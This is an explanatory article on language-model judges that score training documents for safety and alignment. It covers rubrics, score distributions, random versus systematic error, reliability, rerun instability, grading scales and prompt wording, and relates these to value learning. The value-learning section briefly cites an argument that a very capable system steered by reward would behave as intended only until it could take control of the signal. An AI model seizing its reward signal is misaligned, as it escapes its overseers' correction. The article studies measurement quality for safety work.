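# Scoring documents on alignment criteria with language models: noise in the scores and its effect on value learning

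## What does it mean for a language model to score a document?

A language model is a program that computes a probability for each possible next token, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a digit, given the text so far. To score a document with one, people put the document in a prompt, describe some quality, and ask for a number. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), judges started out as an alternative to older automatic measures of machine-written text. Developers now also use them to build training data and to train other models. Judges are attractive because they can score every document in a training set, which can hold hundreds of billions of tokens, far more than any team of people could read.

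The criterion is the quality that the judge scores, such as clarity, safety, or alignment (how far a text agrees with the values that developers want an AI system to have). A rubric is a written description of the criterion and of what each score means.

### From rubric to number

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, print a safety prompt with a scale from 0 to 5, which they took from *Safety Pretraining*, by Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025). A higher number means a less safe text. In shortened form, the levels are these:

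| Score | Level | What puts a text there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Safe | Nothing inappropriate; fit for children |
| 1 | Minimally unsafe | Mild profanity, a passing reference to alcohol |
| 2 | Slightly unsafe | Minor insults; mild financial, legal or medical advice with no disclaimer; brief mentions of politics or religion |
| 3 | Moderately unsafe | Stereotypes without aggressive intent; non-graphic sexual content; brief mentions of weapons or self-harm |
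| 4 | Clearly unsafe | Slurs aimed at people; extremist beliefs; detailed advice that could lead to harm |
| 5 | Highly unsafe | Hate speech, threats, instructions for illegal acts, leaked personal information |

The judge has to start from 0 and give the highest level that applies, without adding up points, so one bad sentence can set the score of a long document. In the prompt's worked example, a remark that the government is corrupt and ought to be overthrown gets a 4.

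In an invented document, a user asks about moving to a new neighbourhood, and the answer repeats an ethnic stereotype in a matter-of-fact tone. This looks like a 3 under the rubric, but a reader who takes the wording for a slur would give it a 4.

Reddy and colleagues used Qwen 3 8B, a fairly small open model, as their judge. Their software puts the rubric, the question and the answer into one prompt and forces the judge to reply in a fixed format (JSON) with two fields, the score and then a short reason. Because the judge writes the score before any reasoning, the stated reason cannot have influenced the score.

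The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at the position where the score belongs. Only the digits 0 to 5 are valid scores. If several tokens represent the same score, we first add their probabilities, as *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does for yes-or-no verdicts. We can then rescale the probabilities of the six scores to sum to 1. Suppose the result for the neighbourhood document is 0.02 for a score of 2, 0.40 for 3, 0.54 for 4 and 0.04 for 5.

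The software then has to pick one digit, and a setting called temperature governs how. At temperature 0 it takes the most probable digit, here always 4. At temperature 1 it draws at random according to the probabilities, so the document gets a 4 in about 54 calls out of 100 and a 3 in about 40. Either way a single digit goes into the file and the rest of the distribution disappears. *TrustJudge* (2025) treats this as a loss of information: two documents with quite different distributions can both end up with a 4. The alternative is to keep the average of the distribution, in which each score k counts in proportion to its probability p(k):

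expected score = Σ k · p(k) = 2(0.02) + 3(0.40) + 4(0.54) + 5(0.04) = 3.6

The spread in this invented case is realistic. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the standard deviation of such distributions for GPT-4o on a standard set of chatbot responses. It averaged about a tenth of the length of the scale when the model gave its score immediately, which would be half a point on a scale from 0 to 5, and about a twenty-fifth when the model wrote out some reasoning first. The lower figure may leave out some of the uncertainty, because Wang and colleagues fixed the reasoning by always taking the most probable token. A judge that samples its reasoning could reason differently on the next call and give a different score.

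Projects use the digit in different ways. Reddy and colleagues scored 939,343 examples for training a chat model and removed the worst 20%. With only six possible scores, the 20% cutoff can easily fall within a large group of examples that have the same score, and they broke these ties at random. Whether the neighbourhood document gets a 3 or a 4 could determine whether a model ever trains on it.

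### Several criteria, and comparisons

A judge can give a document more than one score in a single reading. *DataMan* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to rate documents out of 5 on each of fourteen criteria: accuracy (few errors of grammar, reference or spelling), coherence, language consistency (little mixing of languages), semantic density (little padding), knowledge novelty, topic focus, creativity, professionalism (correct use of technical terms), style consistency, grammatical diversity, structural standardization (a clear, conventional layout), originality, sensitivity (appropriate handling of sensitive topics) and an overall score.

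To produce the fourteen criteria, Peng and colleagues collected documents that were unusually easy or hard for a language model to predict, asked GPT-4 to explain why, and condensed the explanations. So most of the criteria describe what makes text easy or hard for a model to learn from, and only sensitivity has much to do with safety. Their names can be misleading. For example, under the prompt, a text scores high on originality if it repeats itself little, even if it contains no new idea.

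The instructions are less detailed than those in the safety prompt. Each criterion gets one line on what makes a score higher, with nothing on what separates a 3 from a 4. Peng and colleagues checked the prompt against the majority vote of five human annotators and found over 95% agreement, but they used twenty documents chosen to be clearly good or clearly bad. Most of the difficulty in scoring is with documents between those extremes. The fourteen scores are also not independent, because a language model writes its reply from left to right and the earlier scores become part of the input for the later ones.

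Other projects score values more directly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a study of the sources of misaligned behaviour in training data, includes a prompt for scoring each web document separately on quality and misalignment. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) uses a scale from −10 (the text strongly opposes a named value) to +10 (the text strongly supports it).

All of these scores are pointwise, meaning the judge reads one document on its own and gives it a number. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two documents and decides which better meets the criterion. This ranks the documents but doesn't measure how well either meets the criterion, so the better of two harmful documents still ranks higher. Pairwise comparison also takes more computation. Scoring N documents takes N readings, while Peng and colleagues count N(N − 1) comparisons to compare every document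 with every other, which is one reason they chose pointwise scores.

### Value learning

Value learning means fitting a system's idea of what is good from evaluations instead of writing it down by hand. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, argued that any goal simple enough to write down will leave out things people care about, and compared the alternative to image recognition. Nobody can write a rule that picks out cats, but a program can learn to do it from labelled pictures. Soares was thinking of far more powerful systems than today's judges, and of labels on outcomes in the world, but the main worry still applies, which is that a system that learns from labels will pick up whatever the labels track. Soares illustrates this with an old parable about a classifier that was supposed to find tanks hidden among trees. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and the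 ones without on a sunny day, so the classifier learned to measure brightness.

Scores from a judge can enter value learning by three routes.

Developers can use document scores to select training text. Maini and colleagues filtered 600 billion tokens by safety score and rewrote some of the harmful text as safer versions or as dialogues in which an assistant refuses. The model is trained on the text selected using the scores, not on the scores themselves.

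Scores can also be used to train a smaller model. Peng and colleagues paid $13,858 to have GPT-4 score 35,700 documents, about 39 cents each. At that rate, scoring their full collection of 447 billion tokens would have cost well over $100 million. They instead trained a much smaller rater on GPT-4's scores, and it reproduced the overall score on 81.3% of test documents. A reward model applies the same idea to a chatbot's answers. It learns to predict how highly the judge would rate an answer, and its predictions are then used to train the chatbot. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on a judge's preferences between pairs of responses.

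The score can instead be the reward itself. Lee and colleagues also tried this, without a reward model. A judge rated each new answer from 1 to 10, and the average of the judge's score distribution, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, was used as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn more reward. Soares had argued against steering a very capable system by a reward signal, since the system would behave as intended only until it could take control of the signal. Developers still train language models this way, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) allows for rewards from single scores, comparisons or rankings.

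### Target, systematic error and random error

Each route passes on the judge's mistakes along with its judgments, and not all mistakes behave alike. A simple model separates them:

observed score = target score + systematic error + random error

The target score is the score a document should get under the criterion, for instance the average score from many careful human readers. The expected score is the average score the judge model would give the document over unlimited calls with the same prompt. Systematic error is the difference between the expected score and the target score. Random error is the difference between one observed score and the expected score, and it changes from call to call.

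Suppose careful readers would give the neighbourhood document a 3. The judge's expected score was 3.6, so its systematic error on this document is +0.6. Five calls at temperature 1 might go like this:

| Call | Observed | Target | Systematic error | Random error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
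| 5 | 4 | 3 | +0.6 | +0.4 |

The random errors cancel exactly in this example, so the average is 3.6, the expected score. But with the probabilities above, the average of five calls would typically miss the expected score by about 0.27. The average of a thousand calls would be very close to 3.6, which is still 0.6 above the target of 3. Calls 1 and 4 hit the target only because a random error happened to offset the systematic one. Someone who has only the list 3, 4, 4, 3, 4 can estimate the expected score and the size of the random error, but can't detect the systematic error.

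It helps to distinguish random error from systematic error because a change that reduces one can increase the other. If the temperature is set to 0 and nothing else varies, every call returns 4, so the random error falls to zero. But the expected score rises from 3.6 to 4, which increases the systematic error from 0.6 to 1.

Whether an error counts as random also depends on what changes when the scoring is repeated. If a different wording of the rubric would have given a lower score, the difference is a systematic error for a team that always uses the same wording, but part of the random error for a team that draws a new wording for each call.

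Maini and colleagues found systematic error when they tested small LLaMA models as judges. The models often gave a 4 or 5 to texts that both human reviewers and GPT-4o-mini scored 0. One was an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, which opened with a joke about the earth ending in a ball of fire. It got a 4, and the stated reason was "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". Although a single score like that could be chance, the same mistake in the same direction over many documents is systematic error.

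A judge can also be too lenient. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built short science answers so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist points was known in advance. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present, so its total scores were 0.46 points too high on average.

### Reliability and validity

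Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between documents:

reliability = variance of expected scores ÷ (variance of expected scores + variance of random error)

Reliability runs from 0, where the scores are all noise, to 1, where a second round of scoring would repeat the first exactly. For the neighbourhood document, the random error has a variance of 0.36. If that is typical, and the expected scores of a batch of documents have a variance of 1.44, reliability is 1.44 ÷ (1.44 + 0.36), or 0.8. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) follows a common convention of accepting anything above 0.7.

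The same judge can pass or fail that test depending on the documents. If the documents are more alike, with a variance of only 0.36 in their expected scores, its reliability drops to 0.5. Zhu simulated this effect with a related coefficient, which measures how consistently the points of a checklist rank the answers. With the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, the coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the documents that were scored.

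Validity is the degree to which scores reflect the named criterion. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the standard example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but still wrong. Chehbouni and colleagues likewise treat random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

A judge can be reliable without being valid, because the formula for reliability doesn't include the target score. Expected scores contain the systematic error, so when that error differs from document to document, it counts as a stable difference between documents, just as a real difference in safety does. For example, a judge that scored every text by its length would be perfectly reliable.

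The damage a systematic error does depends on whether it affects all documents equally. If the judge scores every document 0.6 too high, their order stays the same, so removing the worst 20% still removes the right ones, but a fixed rule such as "drop everything at 4 or above" would drop too many. If the judge scores jokes about the end of the world too high and everything else correctly, the jokes rank as worse than they should.

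Whether scores can be valid without being reliable is more debatable. A judge's scores for each document might be right on average but vary widely from call to call. Stanford AIMS Lab counts reliability as a precondition for validity. That is correct for a single score, since one from such a judge is weak evidence about the document, but the average of many scores would be close to the correct one.

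All of this assumes a target score, which in practice someone has to supply. It usually comes from human readers, but Chehbouni and colleagues point to studies in which the instructions to human raters were so vague that the raters understood the criteria differently. Maini and colleagues compared their candidate classifiers against held-out scores from GPT-4o-mini. This measures how well a classifier agrees with GPT-4o-mini, so any mistake they share counts as correct.

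## How much does a score change when the same judge reads the same document again?

Wang and colleagues measured the spread using the probabilities a judge computes in a single reading. Other researchers have measured random error more directly by sending the same prompt to the same judge several times and comparing the replies. Some found almost no change, while others saw a fifth of the outcomes change.

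### What differs between two calls

The most obvious source of variation is sampling. Before drawing a token, the software raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to sum to 1. For the document about moving to a new neighbourhood, a score of 4 had a probability of 0.54 at temperature 1. At 0.6, a common default for open models, this rises only to 0.62, and a score of 3 still has a probability of 0.37. So a moderate cut in temperature does little to reduce variation when a document is on the border between two scores.

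A judge that reasons before scoring also samples every word of its reasoning. If an early word choice, such as calling the stereotype a slur, influences the rest of the reasoning, the judge could put nearly all its probability on a 4 in one call and on a 3 in the next.

Even at temperature 0, hosted models give different replies to identical requests. The usual explanation is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the usual GPU programs split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The token probabilities for a document can therefore shift slightly with the number of other requests in the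 batch. The shift only matters when the two most probable tokens are almost tied, but a long passage of reasoning contains many chances for a near-tie, and one changed word can lead to a different verdict.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists two other possible causes. Many large models send each token through only a few of their subnetworks (a design called mixture of experts), and the choice of subnetwork can depend on the other requests in the batch. Providers also spread requests over different versions of their hardware. Ayyagari treats all three causes as hypotheses, because a customer of a hosted model sees only the replies.

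The most direct evidence comes from Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, who tested an open model on a private server. They had it rank ten candidates in each of 100 fixed requests, then repeated the whole set. Two passes gave different rankings for 1.28% of requests when the server was otherwise idle, and for 10.75% when eight other streams of requests were running at the same time. Server load can therefore change a judge's rankings, at least for this one model on one machine. It is less clear how, because the server was already using kernels designed to give the same result at any batch size, which should have prevented the changes. On four commercial services, 12% to 26% of rankings typically changed between two passes on the same day, but Zhu and Zhang leave open whether load explains this.

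They ruled out overnight changes by the provider as an explanation for the differing rankings from commercial services. They had first suspected such changes when they repeated 100 ranking requests after a day and got only 78 identical rankings. They then sent the same requests five times a day on two days. Typical agreement was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days, so waiting made almost no difference. The information that providers return with each reply did not explain the changes either. DeepSeek returned the same label for its model build throughout, but about 12% of its rankings still changed.

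*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) offers some support for the idea that reasoning before the verdict adds variation at temperature 0. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions, and ran each set at least twice. When the judge reasoned first, 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes changed on an unchanged rerun, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% when it gave only a verdict. Some of the verdict-only instructions also left out a request to draft a reference answer and check for errors, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. But under one set of criteria that never asked for a reference answer, the figure still fell from 19.3% to 2.0%. The verdict-only judge also called far more ties, which may partly explain why its outcomes changed less. Reddy and colleagues had the judge give its score before its reason, which should avoid this source of variation.

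Some apparent changes in score come from the software that extracts the score from the judge's reply. Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, found that judges sometimes departed from the required layout, and the software then recorded a wrong or invalid score. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of one judge's replies had no readable verdict, but this almost never happened once the judge had to reply in a fixed format.

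### Repeats with sampling switched on

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, gave three open models the same judging tasks three times each at a temperature of 0.6. They measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when the runs match exactly and 0 when they match no better than a random shuffle of the same scores would. The correction for chance matters most when one score is much more common than the rest. If a judge labels a random 95% of documents safe on each run, two runs will still match on 90.5% of documents on average.

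When the judges answered yes or no to whether a summary contradicted its article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. When they picked the better of two conversations, alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, below the conventional threshold of 0.8. Qwen was the most consistent, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. When the judges scored summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria, Qwen and the DeepSeek distillation were fairly consistent on coherence but very inconsistent on fluency. A judge's random error can therefore differ considerably between two criteria, even when both sound like part of clarity.

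Three runs give only a rough idea of how a judge behaves on any one item. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used fifty runs to test two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which compared 29 pairs of answers at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same question. For the median question, the rate was only 4% or 6%, depending on the judge, and about a third of questions got the same verdict every time. But for each judge, eight of the 29 questions had rates above 20%. The highest rate was 56%, which could exceed 50% because a tie counted as a third outcome.

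Yagubyan reads the 13.6% as the share of verdicts that would change on a rerun. That figure is a little too low, because either of two runs can depart from the usual verdict. With an average of 13.6%, two runs would disagree on between 14% and 24% of questions, depending on how evenly the instability is spread across questions. But the order of the two answers varied at random between trials, so the 13.6% also includes any effect of order, not only the effect of repetition.

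The same judges also scored each answer on its own from 1 to 10, again fifty times. This is closer to how projects score documents. The random error had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single score has a margin of error of about ±1.2. Reliability was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini.

Those two figures look poor partly because Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. In a collection whose expected scores had a variance of 4, rather than about 0.44 as here, the same random error would give a reliability of 0.92. But the error could well be larger in such a collection, because scores near the top of a scale have little room to vary.

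### Repeats at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 made both of Yagubyan's judges more consistent, especially GPT-4o-mini. In ten further comparisons of each pair, the share of verdicts that differed from the usual one fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, although the verdicts on one question still split evenly.

Lau found the same unevenness with pointwise scores. Five commercial models scored real questions and answers from a company's chatbot for relevance, accuracy and completeness, each from 0 to 1, in ten runs at temperature 0 and ten at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly varied, and those from both GPT models were steadier than at temperature 1. The scores from the two Claude models were barely steadier, and Claude Haiku 4.5's completeness scores varied slightly more than at temperature 1. Completeness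 was the least steady criterion overall, perhaps because a judge has to decide for itself what a complete answer would contain. Gemini's accuracy scores at temperature 1 were very steady on most questions but jumped between 0 and 1 for a few answers, which an average could hide.

Ayyagari ran the largest of these tests, with four judges, ten reruns at temperature 0 and fixed answers from ten models. The judges compared each answer with a reference answer on two standard sets of prompts, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. They scored each answer on its own from 1 to 10 on a third set, MT-Bench. The table shows how often two reruns gave different verdicts or, for MT-Bench, different results for which of two models scored higher on a question.

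| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |

The true rates may be higher, because Ayyagari didn't switch off caching and the cloud platform may sometimes have returned a stored reply instead of running the judge again. If this happened more often for some judges than for others, part of the large gap between Haiku and the rest would be an artefact of caching.

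Haiku is the steadiest judge in this table but one of the less steady ones in Lau's study, which used the same temperature setting. The tasks and scales were different, and Lau's prompt allowed any number between 0 and 1. A team can't assume that a steadiness figure measured elsewhere will hold for its own rubric and documents.

The MT-Bench scores also give an estimate of random error for a pointwise judge at temperature 0. Gemini's repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.11 points, much smaller than the 0.6 that Yagubyan found for other judges at temperature 1. The score changed at least once for about 11% of the answers. The standard deviation was 0.21 for answers to follow-up questions, which the judge saw without the earlier conversation. This is some evidence that random error grows when a judge lacks the context to understand a text, as could easily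 happen with excerpts from long documents.

Yorke reports the least steady result at temperature 0. With the standard Arena-Hard instructions, rerunning GPT-4.1 changed 21.2% of outcomes between win, tie and loss, about four times the rate for Gemini on an earlier version of the same benchmark. The design may explain part of the difference. Yorke averaged two verdicts for every outcome, one for each order of the answers, so a change in either could change the outcome. The judge also wrote its own answer to the prompt before comparing the other two, which leaves a lot of text in which two runs can diverge. Under a stricter definition of a win, which counts the weakest preferences as ties, the figure is still 19.3%.

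Some projects try to remove the remaining variation by fixing the random seed, the number that determines which random draws the software makes. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, object that this only repeats one draw. They asked three judges to pick the best of five answers to each question 100 times, at a temperature of 0.25 and with a new seed each time. Agreement between the three judges ranged from 0.167 to 1.00 depending on the seed. A team that had fixed the seed would have seen only one of those values.

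Temperature 0 has a similar drawback, as the neighbourhood document showed. Haldar and Hockenmaier offer weak evidence for their conclusion that switching off sampling makes judges less accurate. Agreement with human labels fell by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points for their three judges, no more than it varied between ordinary runs.

### The chance that two documents swap places

How much a given amount of random error matters depends on how far apart the documents are. Suppose a judge's expected score for document A is higher than for document B by a gap d. Each observed score adds its own random error, and we assume that the two errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The variance of a difference between independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so

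score of A − score of B ~ Normal(d, 2σ²)

The documents swap places when this difference is negative. Its standard deviation is σ√2, which puts zero at d/(σ√2) standard deviations below the mean. The probability is therefore

P(swap) = Φ(−d/(σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the probability of a value below the one given. With a gap of half a point and a random error of half a point, this is Φ(−0.71), or about 24%.

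Two reruns disagree about the order if exactly one of them swaps the documents, which happens with probability 2P(1 − P). Rerun rates like Ayyagari's should be compared with this probability rather than with P.

| Gap d, in units of σ | One reading swaps the order | Two readings disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 46% |
| 1 | 24% | 36% |
| 2 | 8% | 14% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% |

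Real scores are usually whole numbers, so documents often tie where they would otherwise swap order. Suppose a second document has an expected score of 3.1, half a point below the neighbourhood document, with probabilities of 0.12 for a 2, 0.68 for a 3, 0.18 for a 4 and 0.02 for a 5. At temperature 1, it gets the higher score in 11% of readings and the same score in 37%. If the software breaks ties at random, as Reddy and colleagues did, the documents are in the wrong order 29% of the time. The formula gives 28%, so it can be a good approximation even on a scale with six values.

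With a random error of 0.6, the formula also helps explain Yagubyan's pointwise results. The average scores of the two answers to a question typically differed by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. With gaps of that size, scoring each answer once would rank the two in the wrong order about 41% of the time for the first judge and 34% for the second.

The wrong order here means one that differs from the order of the judge's own expected scores. If systematic error makes those expected scores rank two documents incorrectly, a swap would correct the ranking by accident.

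The formula also explains the main failure that Zhu and Zhang report. They tested whether a model could predict from part of a worked arithmetic solution whether the final answer would be right. For each task, the model gave each of four solutions a probability of success. They decided beforehand to trust the model only if a second reading put the four solutions in nearly the same order, with a typical rank correlation of at least 0.90 (1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders). The typical correlation was 0.40, even though the probabilities had typically changed by only 0.007, well within their limit of 0.03.

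Both results are correct. In about 84% of tasks the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so their probabilities should have been almost the same. In the typical group, the two closest probabilities differed by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. With a gap that small, any realistic random error gives a 50% chance that the two solutions swap order. The correlation of 0.40 therefore reflects the choice of solutions as much as any fault in the judge, and the same model might have ranked a more varied set quite consistently.

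### Why other studies find judges steady

Several studies report that repeating the scoring makes little difference. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests how safely models that handle both images and text behave in conversation, reports that the average safety and helpfulness scores of most models barely changed across three reruns of the same scoring. Single scores may still have changed a lot, because averaging reduces random error. If the random errors are independent and have standard deviation σ, the error of an average over n items has standard deviation σ/√n, so an average over 500 items is about 22 times steadier than one score.

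In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o Mini scored each of 200 items ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The score of a single item varied with a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the 95% confidence intervals for the averages were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These widths are roughly what the square-root rule predicts, since the standard error is 0.05/√200, or 0.0035, and a 95% interval is about four standard errors wide, or 0.014.

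Yorke's reruns follow the same pattern. The three total scores were 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 on a scale from 0 to 100, although a fifth of the outcomes had changed. Between the first two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other. Those counts differ by seven, and a difference of about ten would be typical if each change were decided by a coin toss.

Models with close average scores can still change rank between reruns. In Ayyagari's study, every rerun with Gemini as judge produced the same top three and top five models on Arena-Hard. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the top three differed in more than half of the pairs of reruns.

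Some studies found that single verdicts were steady too, so averaging doesn't explain every steady result. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a judge compared each of 800 pairs 20 times, and very few verdicts differed from the usual verdict for that pair. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), twelve models judged full datasets five times at temperature 0 under three prompts, and the lowest agreement for any combination was 95.54%. The smaller models were often steadier.

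Part of this disagreement comes from describing similar results differently. Agreement of 95.54% means a disagreement rate of 4.46%, close to the 4.94% for Gemini that Ayyagari presents as evidence of instability. The choice of measure also affects how stable a judge appears. When Zhu and Zhang repeated their 100 rankings of ten candidates after a day, 78% of the rankings were identical, 95% had the same candidate in first place, and 98.6% of all pairs of candidates were in the same order. The share of identical rankings is the lowest of the three because a single swap between neighbours makes a whole ranking count as changed.

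The rest probably comes from how many close cases a dataset contains. Ayyagari's Gemini judge gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. This disagreement rate was between 34% and 40% for every judge on both comparison benchmarks, so the judges differed mainly in how many comparisons they gave mixed verdicts on.

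Yorke tested whether outcomes change more often when the answers are close, using one run to measure how strongly the judge preferred an answer and the other runs to count changes. When the first run showed no preference, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a rerun. The rate was 33.8% for the slightest preference, and 17.6%, 4.3% and 5.5% for the three stronger levels. The same judge would therefore have looked more consistent on a dataset made up mostly of clear cases.

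## How much do the prompt, the scale and the choice of judge matter?

The rerun tests kept the scoring set-up fixed, so they could not reveal systematic error from the choice of scale, prompt wording or judge. Changing any of these can change the expected score.

### The scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, including ones on toxic statements, moral choices and the quality of summaries. Every rater scored every item on every scale, so differences between raters or items can't explain differences between the scales.

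They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It treats each score as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item, an effect of the rater and a residual. For a single rater's score,

ICC = variance between items ÷ (variance between items + variance between raters + residual variance)

Unlike an ordinary correlation, the ICC falls when one rater is consistently harsher than another. If one rater gives three documents 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is perfect but the ICC is 0.67. If the second rater gives 3, 4 and 5, the ICC drops to 0.33.

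To compare people with models, Li and colleagues averaged each item's twelve human scores and its six model scores, then computed the ICC between the two sets of averages.

| Scale | ICC between human and model averages | Mean gap, as a share of the scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models agree best with people on a 0 to 5 scale. The evidence that this scale is better than 0 to 10 is moderate, and the evidence that it is better than 0 to 100 is weak. It had the highest ICC on four of the six benchmarks, but 0 to 100 did better on sentence similarity and 0 to 10 did better on open-ended questions, and each benchmark supplied only 25 items. When they reran one judge, Gemini, at four temperatures, its ICC with people on the 0 to 100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784 with no steady trend.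 That range is wider than any difference in the table. An average of six judges varies less than a single judge, but the difference of 0.013 between the best two scales could still easily be due to chance.

The raters could also give fractional scores on every scale, so the experiment compares numerical ranges but doesn't show how many levels a scale needs. Many projects allow only whole numbers, which gives six possible scores on a 0 to 5 scale and 101 on a 0 to 100 scale.

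The same study compared each judge's scores across the three scales, after rescaling them all to run from 0 to 1. The average ICC was 0.96 on moral choices and 0.95 on toxic statements, but 0.74 on open-ended questions, where the weakest judge, Mistral 7B, had an ICC of 0.48. The judges ran at temperature 1, so part of this disagreement is random error that would also appear between two runs on the same scale.

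Judges don't always use the whole scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked four open models to score proposed solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models spread their scores over most of the scale, while scores from two Qwen3 models clustered near 10, especially the larger model's.

When many documents get the top score, a team can't use the scores to tell which of them are better. If 80% of documents get a 10, at least 64% of all pairs tie, compared with 10% if all ten scores are equally common.

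Repeated calls can recover some of this. Son and colleagues scored each solution 64 times and used the average, which can separate a solution that always gets a 10 from one that sometimes gets a 9. On these averages, the larger Qwen judge put a correct solution above a wrong one 69.5% of the time (counting a tie as half), about as often as the GPT-OSS judges, at 69.0% and 71.4%. But its top choice was correct for only 62.6% of problems, compared with 72.1% and 67.2% for the GPT-OSS judges. A team that can make only one call per document can't use averaging to break ties.

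Judges can also leave the levels between the middle and the ends of a scale almost unused. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, had four judges score chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users to please them. The rubric described levels 1, 3 and 5 but not 2 and 4, and each judge gave a 2 or a 4 in only 0.8% to 3.3% of its votes, so the scale had about three levels in practice. The safety prompt that Reddy and colleagues used describes all six of its levels, which may prevent this.

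### The wording of the prompt

The wording of a prompt can change how close scores come to the correct ones. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentJudgeBench* on plans written by AI agents. Each plan lists the software tools to call, their inputs and their order. Each request had a known correct plan, so a program could compute a reference score for every plan. The judges scored each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four criteria. Verma and colleagues measured agreement as 100% minus the average difference between the judges' scores and the program's.

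When the judge had no correct plan to compare with, the standard prompt made 1 the default score. Verma and colleagues also tried a default of 0.5. On the hardest requests, this raised agreement by only 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points for plans from the three strongest models, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for plans from the two weakest. This is probably because a default of 1 gives unearned credit mainly to plans with mistakes. If so, the wording changed the gap between the scores of good and bad plans as well as their overall level.

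Another test compared a free-form prompt with one that required a separate score for each criterion in a fixed format. The structured prompt raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points for one judge scoring one model's plans. With a different judge and a different model's plans, agreement rose by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but fell by 0.8 on hard ones. So which prompt works better may depend on the judge and the documents.

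These effects are mostly larger than those of temperature and of turning a judge's reasoning on or off. Temperature changed agreement by at most 0.6 points, and reasoning changed it by at most 0.3. But each figure is an average over thousands of plans, so a higher temperature could still make individual scores much less consistent.

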